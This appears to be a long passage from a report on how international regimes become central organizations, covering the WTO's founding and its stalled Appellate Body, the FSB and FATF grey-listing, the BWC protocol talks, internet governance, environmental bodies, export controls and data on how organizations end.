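In the early 1990s, the United States and the EC each took roughly a fifth of the world's goods imports, excluding trade among EC members. Suppose a country exported $10 billion of goods a year and sold to the two markets in proportion to their size, so that about $4 billion of its exports depended on them. Suppose also that the new patent rules and other obligations would cost it $100 million a year more than it gained from the rest of the package.

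If the old GATT had stayed in force for everyone, this country would have saved $100 million a year by refusing, without putting any of its exports at risk. After the two withdrawals, refusing would leave the whole $4 billion in exports without a guarantee. If higher tariffs then cut those exports by a tenth, the country would lose $400 million in sales and would have to recover $300 million of that elsewhere to do as well as by accepting. So it would probably accept, even though the package left it worse off than before the round.

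Tariffs would not automatically rise for a country that refused, because the United States and the EC could still choose to keep them low. But the country would then depend on that choice, as China did outside the GATT. Chinese goods entered the United States at normal tariff rates, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress regularly argued about ending it.

A large group of countries might have resisted by refusing together, since American and European exporters would then also have lost guaranteed access to those countries' markets. Steinberg notes that developing countries struggled to hold a common position during the round. They tended to unite on one issue at a time, so a richer country could win over a member of the group by offering it something on another issue.

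### Power and mutual gains

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), an earlier article by Steinberg, argues that governments open trade rounds with law-based bargaining and close them with power-based bargaining. In the opening stage, each government takes seriously the others' right to refuse, so the agenda must offer something to everyone. In the closing stage, the governments with the largest markets use pressure from outside the rules to get what they want. Every member formally agrees at the end, but the results are lopsided and can leave some members worse off. Steinberg calls consensus in the GATT and the WTO "organized hypocrisy".

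Schmidt describes this ending as a series of linked concessions. Japan opened its rice market partly because it expected to gain from stronger intellectual property rules. India accepted those rules, despite riots at home, partly because the United States was opening its textile market. The United States could do that because farmers who stood to gain from the agreement had more votes in Congress than the textile industry. Julio Lacarte, the Uruguayan diplomat who chaired the group on the GATT's functioning, also defended such packages, arguing that developing countries could offset losses in one area with gains in another.

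These accounts can be reconciled. A country may gain from a package and still prefer to let others sign while it keeps the benefits without signing. The withdrawal plan removed that option, so it would have been useful even if every member had stood to gain. But it also worked on countries that expected to lose. Robert Hudec, an American expert on trade law, observed at the time that rich countries were offering developing countries nothing for their concessions except not destroying the market access they already had.

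Schmidt's evidence is strongest for governments with something to trade, and he concedes that the least-developed countries had the least to gain and took the smallest part in the talks. He never mentions the withdrawal plan, and as the chief American negotiator he had good reason to remember the talks as an exchange of favours. Patterson and Patterson found no sign that developing countries were trying to block the new organization or change it greatly, which could mean that these countries liked it or that they saw no use in objecting.

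Steinberg's account, which is based on power, explains how the package was extended to weaker countries better than it explains how the two largest markets, the United States and the EC, settled its contents. The two had agreed on their plan in 1991 but needed another two years to finish the round because they still disagreed about farm subsidies and other issues. In the last days, the EC refused to give up its limits on American films and television programmes. The head of Hollywood's trade association wanted the whole agreement called off, but President Clinton went ahead without a deal on this point.

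Schmidt also credits a hopeful mood in 1993, with the Cold War over and, by his account, the big economies growing. The Soviet collapse probably helped, but Western Europe was in recession that year, and Japanese share prices had been falling since 1990. No war or financial crash explains the timing either. The proposals of 1990 responded to problems that had built up inside the GATT for more than a decade, and Congress set the deadline.

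### Rulings the loser could not block

The biggest gain in authority came from reversing the consensus rule for disputes. Under the WTO agreement, members adopt a ruling unless everyone agrees to reject it. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorizing retaliation.

In return for losing their veto, governments got a right of appeal. The WTO created an Appellate Body of seven people. Three of them would hear each case, and they could uphold, change or overturn a panel's legal findings.

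A losing government still does not have to change its laws. If it refuses, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, up to the value of the trade it has lost. If an illegal tariff costs Brazil $200 million in exports a year, Brazil may impose extra duties that cut the offender's exports by a similar amount. Retaliation works much better for a large market than for a small one, whose duties a big exporter would hardly notice.

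The EC had supported the new organization partly because it expected the organization to end American sanctions under Section 301. Patterson and Patterson thought this hope was exaggerated. The new rules would not forbid the United States from using Section 301, but they would make the country more likely to face consequences for doing so.

### How the veto came back

The drafters had reversed the consensus rule for rulings but not for appointments, so every WTO member must still agree before anyone can join the Appellate Body. The United States began blocking appointments, and nobody replaced the Appellate Body's members as their terms ended. In December 2019 only one was left, though three are needed to hear a case, and that person's term ended a year later.

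Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The members cannot adopt the panel's ruling while the appeal is pending, so the ruling has no legal effect. In practice, the losing government can again veto a ruling, as it could under the GATT.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American government says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

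The complaint has some basis. Steinberg argued in 2009, well before the body stopped working, that it was making more law than governments had expected because they were too divided to overrule it. But he also thought this law tended to open markets further, which had long been an American aim. The complaint also does not justify stopping all appeals while members discuss reform, and Colombia's group objects to that stoppage.

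Some members, including the EU, China and Brazil, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent that the United States had imposed after two Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, but the rules allow it to delay a panel only once. If Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal and leave the case unresolved.

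### Reform talks in 2026

In 2022 WTO members promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024, but missed the deadline. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by two WTO specialists, members have reported agreement only on the need to give developing countries better access to the system, and they still differ on the details.

New rules have been just as hard to agree on. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but issued no joint declaration. They failed to renew a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films, and the ban lapsed for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). They also failed to add to the WTO's rules an investment agreement that a smaller group of members had negotiated, according to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*.

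That second failure results partly from the single undertaking. In the 1970s a group of willing countries could sign a code and leave the others out. The WTO agreement requires consensus to add such a deal to its rules, so one member can block it, even if the deal would place no duties on that member. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of an agreement on electronic commerce among some members, while the EU defended her.

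The United States now questions unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment, the principle at the centre of the trade regime. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in October that it "warrants reform" because it can create free riders (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026)). Concern about free riding was also the main reason the United States first supported the idea of a new organization in the 1990s. It then wanted every country to accept the same obligations, whereas Greer would rather let the United States treat countries differently.

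Four ambassadors are leading talks on decision-making, basic principles, development and fair competition. Their reports in October described progress, but this was mostly a matter of how many papers and meetings there had been, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026). Members were still debating how to organize the discussion. On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that no area of negotiation had yet returned to substantive bargaining, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The chair of the talks on fishing subsidies was more hopeful and wanted to start work on a text early in 2027. The next conference of ministers is due in 2028.

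The method that closed the Uruguay Round would be hard to use again. Steinberg points out that the United States and the EU have since signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements that separately guarantee market access. If they left the WTO to start a new organization, their partners could refuse to follow and still rely on those guarantees. Developing countries also learned to combine their demands across several issues, which makes them harder to divide. The method also depended on the United States and Europe wanting the same organization, which they no longer clearly do.

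### The four tests

| Test | GATT, 1948 | WTO, 1995 | WTO, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Provisional agreement, no organization in law | Permanent treaty, legal personality | Unchanged |
| Standing machinery | Borrowed staff of a commission for the ITO | Own secretariat, budget, councils and Appellate Body | Same, but the Appellate Body has no members |
| Authority | A losing government can block a ruling | Rulings bind unless every member rejects them, new rules usually need consensus | A losing government can block a ruling by appealing, unless it has accepted arbitration |
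| Common coverage | Core rules for the founders, with exceptions for older laws | One package for all members, four optional agreements | Same package, with many separate trade deals and open American doubts about equal treatment |

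## Finance: G7 forums that became standing bodies without a treaty

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates how governments regulate banks and financial markets, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. Both grew out of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and later gained more members, a permanent staff and regular reviews of how well countries follow the standards. But governments founded them by political agreement rather than by treaty, so they never needed the approval from the US Congress that the International Trade Organization failed to get.

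### A forum after the Asian crisis

A currency crisis that began in Thailand in 1997 spread through East Asia and exposed weak banks in several countries. National supervisors, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and separate committees for banking, insurance and securities each watched part of the financial system. In October 1998, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank, to consult other bodies on how to strengthen the system, as he recalls in *Evolving Cooperation and Coordination in Financial Market Surveillance*. He recommended a forum where all these bodies could meet. In Bonn in February 1999, the G7 approved the Financial Stability Forum, which first met in Washington that April.

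One of the Forum's first jobs was to collect existing financial standards and choose 12 to promote worldwide. But the countries whose practices it most wanted to change were not members, which weakened their commitment to the standards, according to *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016). Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, argued in 1999 that it was unreasonable to expect sovereign governments to follow rules "forced" on them by a process they took no part in, according to New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013).

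### From Forum to Board

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. In November the leaders of the G20, which includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, called on the Forum to admit more countries. On 2 April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman's failure, they replaced the Forum with the FSB. They needed only a summit declaration, so they did not have to wait for countries to ratify a treaty, as the WHO's founders had.

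The Forum included authorities from 12 jurisdictions, mostly the G7 and smaller financial centres such as Singapore. The FSB has 24, including every G20 country, plus the EU. The IMF, the World Bank and several international committees of regulators are also members. Other countries can join one of six regional groups, but only the members take decisions, by consensus.

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives the FSB a broader mandate to look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the committees that write standards, and work with the IMF on early warning exercises. The FSB can write its own standards where no other body is responsible or where a problem affects several parts of finance. Member jurisdictions promise to implement international standards and undergo periodic peer reviews.

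The FSB's secretariat works in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. The BIS has funded the secretariat, though in 2012 the FSB's members asked a committee to look for additional sources of money.

None of these commitments is legally binding. Article 23 reads in full: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." The other members can report and pressure a government that ignores a standard, but they cannot take it to court under the charter.

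In 2011 the G20 asked for the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to be put on a more permanent basis. The Board's members took what the FSB (2018) calls a "gradual approach", and on 28 January 2013 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law. This gave it legal personality, which the OSCE's members still cannot agree on for their own organization, and it only had to satisfy one country's law. But its Swiss status does not create treaty obligations for other governments.

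The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum capital standards for banks, did not go even this far. Central bank governors founded it in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and it remains a committee of central banks and supervisors that meets at the BIS. Its standards take effect only when national authorities put them into their own rules. The committee is a member of the FSB and reports to it, but the FSB's charter protects the independence of standard-setting bodies like it.

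### A temporary task force becomes permanent

At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to examine how drug traffickers moved their profits through the financial system. It had 16 members, a temporary mandate and three full-time staff. In 1990 the members agreed on 40 recommendations, and in 1991 they began checking whether each member was following them.

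After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members extended FATF's work to terrorist financing, and in 2012 they added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 because they expected these problems to last. By then the secretariat had about 50 staff at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, according to FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). FATF's legal basis was still weak, since the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) contains the same sentence as the FSB's charter, saying that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

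### How FATF gets countries to comply

FATF cannot fine a government or overrule its laws. It relies on a sequence of steps:

1. The members agree on recommendations. Countries should, for example, make money laundering a crime and require banks to find out who really owns a company that opens an account.
2. Experts from other countries evaluate each country. A team of about five visits for roughly ten working days. It grades the country's laws against the 40 recommendations and their results against 11 goals. Nine regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank use the same method, so the evaluations also reach countries outside FATF.
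3. A country with poor grades normally gets a year to improve. In the previous round of evaluations, failing to comply fully or largely with 20 recommendations was enough to trigger a review.
4. If progress is too slow, FATF agrees on an action plan with the government and can put the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.
5. FATF removes the country once it has completed nearly all of the plan and a visit confirms that the reforms are under way. Countries that do not cooperate can end up on the "black list". FATF then asks all governments to require extra checks on business with them and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

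Being on the grey list brings no official sanctions, but banks react to it. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains how. Suppose a German company pays a supplier in Kenya, which was on the list in June 2026. The bank's software would normally process the payment automatically, but after a listing it may send the payment to an employee, who asks for invoices or details of the supplier's owners. The extra work costs money, and a bank that earns little from its Kenyan business may close its accounts with Kenyan banks. Banks also have reason to be careful because national regulators can punish them for handling criminal money.

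By February 2019 FATF had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. In 2015 it examined the terrorist-financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 passed new legislation. These are FATF's own figures, and some of those countries might have acted anyway. Countries have found it easier to change laws than to get results. In 2019, about 90 per cent of the countries assessed received one of the two lowest of four grades for stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, and none received the highest.

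FATF's first public list, in 2000, caused resentment. It named 15 jurisdictions, including Israel, Russia and the Bahamas, none of which belonged to FATF. According to *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021), FATF did not comprehensively assess each one first. Concerns about the political and economic effects led the IMF and the World Bank to get involved, and in 2002 they agreed on a common evaluation method with FATF. Israel and Russia later became members, although FATF suspended Russia in 2023 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

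### What a listing costs

The cost of a grey listing is hard to measure. Countries are listed because their controls are weak, and those weaknesses may put investors off even without a listing. Banks can also react to an expected listing before it happens.

In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been listed. They compared the three quarters on either side of a listing with other periods, and used an algorithm to select control variables from 2,842 candidates, such as interest rates and credit ratings. Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5). But grey-listing accounted for only about 0.7 per cent of their observations, and when they narrowed the window to one quarter on either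 side, the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect using similar methods and data on 86 countries, 45 of which were listed at some point. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decision, to separate the effect of the listing from what banks already knew. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss when they left the list.

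For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion in inflows per quarter, compared with $650 million under the highest of Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates. The mix of countries explains little of this gap, because Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for capital flows to emerging and developing economies alone is only about 2.5 per cent. The lower range is more credible because Lagarda and Verastegui studied more listed countries and ran a test around the publication date.

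Other research is mixed. Collin and colleagues, whose work both papers review, used monthly data from the bank messaging network SWIFT and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, with no consistent change in payments sent. Kudrle's earlier study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect.

Morris and colleagues compared 173 countries over 2000–2019 and found the clearest signs of harm from FATF listing between 2008 and 2015. After 2016, listing was also associated with some improvements, such as fewer bad loans. They suggest that investors may have started to see a listing as a sign of reform, because from February 2016 FATF added only countries that had committed to an action plan. They warn that their correlations do not prove causation.

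On balance, a listing probably reduces inflows, especially to poorer countries. The threat of one can be useful even where the economic damage is small. Morris and colleagues describe governments that warned of such damage to overcome domestic opposition to new laws. But a fall in recorded flows does not show that money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that some of the money may have moved to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, which are harder for governments to monitor.

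### FATF and the FSB in 2026

FATF began a new round of evaluations in 2025, with more emphasis on whether laws work in practice. More than 200 jurisdictions now take part in its network (FATF, 2026). At its June 2026 meeting, it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye and took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list. It added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which left 22 jurisdictions on the list, including Bulgaria, Kuwait and Vietnam (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). In October 2025, the black list was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar (Legality Simplified, *FATF Updates List of High-Risk and Monitored Jurisdictions*).

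None of the 22 grey-listed jurisdictions is a FATF member in its own right, so the old complaint about unequal treatment still has some merit. But FATF does list members. It added Türkiye to the grey list in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and later removed both.

The FSB has no comparable list for countries that fall short of banking standards. In *Financial Stability Board (FSB)*, Germany's Bundesbank describes the FSB's job as identifying weaknesses in the financial system, proposing action and monitoring the results.

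### Are they central organizations?

Neither FATF nor the FSB is legally a formal international organization. Like most of the bodies that became more formal in Vabulas and Snidal's count, they gained a secretariat but no treaty. FATF's anniversary history does call it an international organization, but under the mandate adopted the same year, its members work together "in the form of a task force". The subtitle of Pagliari (2013), in *Governing Financial Stability*, describes the FSB as an "emerging pillar" of global economic governance.

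FATF has the better claim to be central in practice. It is the only body that sets the standards in its field, and nearly every country has agreed to follow them and be evaluated. It can also impose financial costs on a country that has never joined, which many treaty-based organizations cannot do. In March 2019 the UN Security Council made one of FATF's principles binding, that governments must criminalize all forms of terrorist financing. But FATF's power depends on banks in the main financial centres acting on its lists.

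The FSB has a weaker claim to being a central organization. It coordinates separate bodies for banking, insurance, securities and accounting, but those bodies still write most of the standards, so financial regulation remains a regime complex.

### The four tests

| Test | Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | FSB, late 2026 | FATF, 1989 | FATF, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by G7 ministers and central bank governors | Non-binding charter, association under Swiss law | G7 summit decision, temporary mandate | Non-binding, open-ended mandate |
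| Standing machinery | Small secretariat at the BIS | Larger secretariat at the BIS | Three full-time staff | Secretariat at the OECD, with a budget paid by members |
| Authority | Exchanges information and promotes other bodies' standards | Reviews members and coordinates standards, but cannot bind them | Studies the problem and proposes measures | Evaluates and lists countries, with banks adding the pressure |
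| Common coverage | G7 at first, then a few other financial centres | 24 jurisdictions and the EU, with regional groups for others | 16 members | One set of standards for more than 200 jurisdictions, written by about 40 members |

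## Regimes that never became central organizations

Governments have left several important fields without a central organization, sometimes after years of trying to create one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and private bodies run the internet's address system. Environmental rules come from several hundred separate treaties, and informal groups of supplier countries coordinate export controls. The Baruch Plan and the International Trade Organization also failed, but governments later created other central bodies for nuclear energy and trade, which they have not done in these four fields.

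### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but provides no way to check that governments comply. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action.

Interest in inspections grew in the early 1990s, after governments learned of secret programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union and adopted a Chemical Weapons Convention with its own inspectorate. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), the United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but hoped that more openness would deter cheating. Talks on a protocol began in Geneva in 1995. The United States insisted that negotiators avoid the word "verification", according to the Arms Control Association's *Biological Weapons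 Breakdown*.

In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, tried to end the talks with a compromise text. NTI, a security think tank in Washington, lists its main elements:

- declarations of the facilities and activities that a government could most easily divert to weapons
- consultations about unclear declarations, possibly with a visit
- visits to randomly selected sites to check the declarations
- investigations when one state accused another of developing, making or using biological weapons

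On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text "even with changes". In the speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the chemical weapons model did not fit biology. A limited number of recognizable plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, so inspectors can visit them all. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of biological facilities that might matter.

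A country might have 10,000 such facilities, declare 100 of them and receive five visits a year. If a secret programme were equally likely to be in any of the 10,000, inspectors would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of visiting it in a given year. A government hiding a programme would also try to keep it out of the declared facilities. Mahley added that visits could expose trade secrets and defensive research, and that the text did not meet American requirements for ratification.

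His argument was stronger against random visits than against the protocol as a whole. He called the declared sites "almost randomly-selected", but the protocol was meant to cover the sites easiest to misuse. Investigations of a specific accusation would not have depended on chance either.

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to treat a facility as innocent if it held less than a set quantity of germs, although a few kilograms could be enough for an attack and a laboratory could grow that much within days. Many developing countries wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over arms control visits. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan rejected the chairman's text as a basis for agreement and asked to return to the earlier draft.

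Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the negotiations who said that the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, a former Clinton adviser, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. Although Ward had reason to blame other countries too, he documents their demands in detail. But he also writes that China and some developing countries attacked the chairman's text late in the chemical weapons talks, which succeeded after further concessions. The American decision ended the chance of a similar bargain, though success was far from certain.

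That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not revive the protocol. At a review conference in December, the American delegation asked to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year because of the dispute.

In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to set up a support unit, which opened in Geneva in August 2007 with a staff of three. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) calls the decision a landmark, since the convention did not provide for institutional support. The unit helps governments carry out the convention but has no power to inspect them.

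### The talks of 2026

Since a review conference in 2022, a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the convention. The group, which works by consensus, is considering two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation and assistance, which developing countries want. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the August session, says that most delegations broadly supported the draft but that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions.

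By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft was further from adoption than this figure suggests, because all of the agreement is provisional and no state has to stand by any part of it if the whole document fails. The draft also falls well short of the 2001 protocol. In August, delegates were still negotiating what later discussions on verification might cover.

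*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that in September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification mechanisms. But at the August session the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification. It also resisted letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the EU, pay into a trust fund for assistance.

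The working group's last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. One candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

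### Internet governance

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated internet names and addresses since 1998, originally under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. Engineers in voluntary groups write most of the technical standards.

At a UN summit on the information society in Geneva in 2003, China, Brazil and other countries objected to the special role of the United States. The delegates could not agree on an alternative and asked the UN to convene a working group. In 2005 the group proposed four options, including a council of governments that would take over the Commerce Department's role. The EU also called for more government involvement, but the United States refused to give up its oversight.

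The second summit, in Tunis that November, left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that cannot make binding decisions. The American government had a strong position because the existing system worked and would continue if the talks failed, so only its opponents needed an agreement.

The dispute moved to the ITU in December 2012, when its members met in Dubai to revise telecommunication regulations from 1988. Russia and several other states proposed giving governments more control over internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal. The final regulations still contained articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and the conference adopted a separate, non-binding resolution on the internet. Eighty-nine states signed the regulations. Another 55 eligible states did not sign at the conference, including the United States, Britain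 and Japan, mainly because they feared the text would open the way to government control of the internet. States that never accepted the new regulations remained under the 1988 version, so the attempt to widen the ITU's rules left its members more divided.

In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance increased the pressure on the US government to give up its oversight of the internet's address system. The Commerce Department let its last contract for the system expire in 2016 and handed oversight to ICANN's community of companies, engineers, users and governments. This resolved part of the old complaint without giving the UN a role.

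### A world environment organization

In 1970 the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency. Two years later the UN General Assembly created a weaker body, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), based in Nairobi. UNEP is part of the UN, has no founding treaty of its own, and depends heavily on voluntary contributions.

Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa proposed a global environmental organization in 1997, and more than 40 countries backed a French proposal for one in 2007. Before the Rio conference of 2012, the EU and African governments wanted to turn UNEP into a specialized agency like the WHO. The United States and several other countries opposed the change.

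The conference decided to strengthen UNEP instead. The General Assembly gave every UN member a seat on UNEP's governing body, which previously had 58 members, and promised UNEP more money from the UN's regular budget. It did this by resolution rather than by treaty, so no parliament had to ratify the changes.

The supporters had also disagreed about whether a new organization should coordinate existing treaties or enforce them. Many developing countries worried that a strong body would restrict their growth. The treaties on ozone, climate, endangered species and biodiversity already had their own members and decision-making conferences, and most had their own secretariats. In 1932 the telegraph and radio unions could merge easily because they shared one bureau. A central environment organization would have had to bring together many separate offices, or leave them in place and add another.

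### Export controls

Supplier countries have not tried to turn their main export control groups into treaty organizations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, followed in 1996. In each group the members agree on common lists, but each government decides which exports to license.

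The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which Western governments could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. The new group includes Russia and has no such veto, so the end of the Cold War made this regime looser.

Vabulas and Snidal suggest that informality suits security matters because governments can cooperate without accepting binding limits on their own decisions and can keep sensitive discussions secret. Governments may want to publish a list of controlled goods, for example, but not the information that suppliers share about suspicious buyers. Security partnerships also change faster than treaties.

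The biological weapons talks gave suppliers another reason for caution. Ward describes a proposal, led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China, that would have worked as follows:

1. A supplier would have to license a sale if the buyer's government promised to use the goods only for permitted purposes.
2. If the supplier refused and consultations failed, the buyer's government could take the case to a panel of experts.
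3. The panel would decide by majority vote, and its ruling would bind both sides.
4. Members would have to dissolve existing arrangements such as the Australia Group, an informal body that controls exports useful for chemical and biological weapons.

The supplier might have had to reveal secret intelligence about the buyer to win a case. A formal organization open to every country could therefore have weakened the controls. Staying informal lets suppliers choose their partners, but they can still disagree. All three groups work by consensus, so Russia, a member of each, can block changes to their lists.

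### The four tests

| Test | Biological weapons | Internet | Environment | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, but no organization | Mostly private bodies | Many treaties, with UNEP based on a UN resolution | Political understandings |
| Standing machinery | Small support unit | ICANN's staff and a UN forum | UNEP and separate treaty secretariats | Help from member governments, small secretariat for Wassenaar |
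| Authority | No inspectors | ICANN coordinates names and addresses, UN forum cannot decide | Depends on the treaty | Each government licenses its own exports |
| Common coverage | Most countries | One address system, two sets of telecommunication rules | All UN members in UNEP, different members in each treaty | Selected supplier countries |

### How common informal bodies have become

The nine consolidations may make these regimes look rarer than they are. Vabulas and Snidal find that the number of formal organizations has grown little since the 1990s, while the number of informal bodies has risen quickly since the 1980s. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which covers the memberships of 195 countries, finds that one third of the organizations now operating are informal. It defines informal organizations more broadly than Vabulas and Snidal do, including any founded on a non-binding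 instrument, even if it has a secretariat.

Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that states prefer informal bodies when domestic politics would make a formal one hard to approve, or when their negotiators are independent enough to want to keep their freedom of action. If states disagree, the more powerful ones tend to get the form they want.

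Informal bodies are especially common in security. Vabulas and Snidal classify 32 per cent of their 149 informal bodies as mainly concerned with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organizations. They know of no formal organization that has turned into an informal body.

### How often organizations die or merge

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) traced 561 formal organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average.

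| What happened by 2015 | Organizations | Share of all 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a successor | 61 | 11% |
| Merged or absorbed | 40 | 7% |
| Dissolved | 58 | 10% |
| Lapsed into inactivity | 48 | 9% |
| Founding treaty expired, or cause unknown | About 11 | 2% |
| Still existed | 343 | 61% |

About 18 per cent of the organizations therefore ended in a replacement or merger, and slightly more were dissolved or faded away. The 18 per cent overstates how often regimes consolidated, because a merger of two organizations is counted twice and a successor may be no stronger than the body it replaced. But it leaves out consolidation within surviving organizations, such as the growth of IAEA safeguards.

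Technical bodies were also less likely to end than most others, and those that did were more often replaced or merged. Security and economic bodies more often dissolved or lapsed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that demand for common technical standards usually survives the organization that set them, while a change in relations between states can remove the reason for a security body.

Large shocks destroy some organizations and prompt governments to found others. Of the 47 organizations that existed when the First World War began, 16 had ended by 1929. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organizations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Governments founded many new ones just after each world war.

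Only 13 per cent of the informal bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's data had died without a replacement, but many of them are young, so this does not prove that they last longer than formal organizations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that only 21 major organizations have died since 1815. A government that accepts a badly designed central body, hoping to replace it later, may therefore have to wait a long time.

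By 2017, one in fourteen informal bodies had become fully formal. The share that eventually will may be higher, because so many of these bodies are young. Among those that were no longer purely informal, 11 of 55, or one in five, had become fully formal. That probably overestimates the eventual share, because it excludes bodies that have stayed informal for decades, whose members may prefer them that way.

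## Why loose arrangements harden: the explanations tested on the cases

Governments have left most loose arrangements loose, so a good explanation of why some harden should also explain why the others don't. Political scientists have stressed five causes: the problem governments need to solve, sudden shocks, the power of the strongest states, pressure from earlier cooperation, and the difficulty of building something new. The nine consolidations provide one test of these explanations, and failed attempts, such as the health merger of the 1920s and the biological weapons protocol of 2001, provide another.

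| Case | Trigger | Sponsor | Main resister | Secretariat beforehand | Authority gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and telegraph, 1932 | Growing overlap between services | Both conferences, with a draft by a Bern official | United States, over matters left to private companies | One, shared | Gained compulsory arbitration for all disputes |
| Health, 1948 | Second World War | Brazil and China, then the United States | Latin American states, for their own bureau | Several, separate | Gained rules that bind unless a state opts out |
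| Drugs, 1961 | Overlapping treaties | United States at first | United States by the end | One, shared | Gained control of more crops, lost the strict export limits of 1953 |
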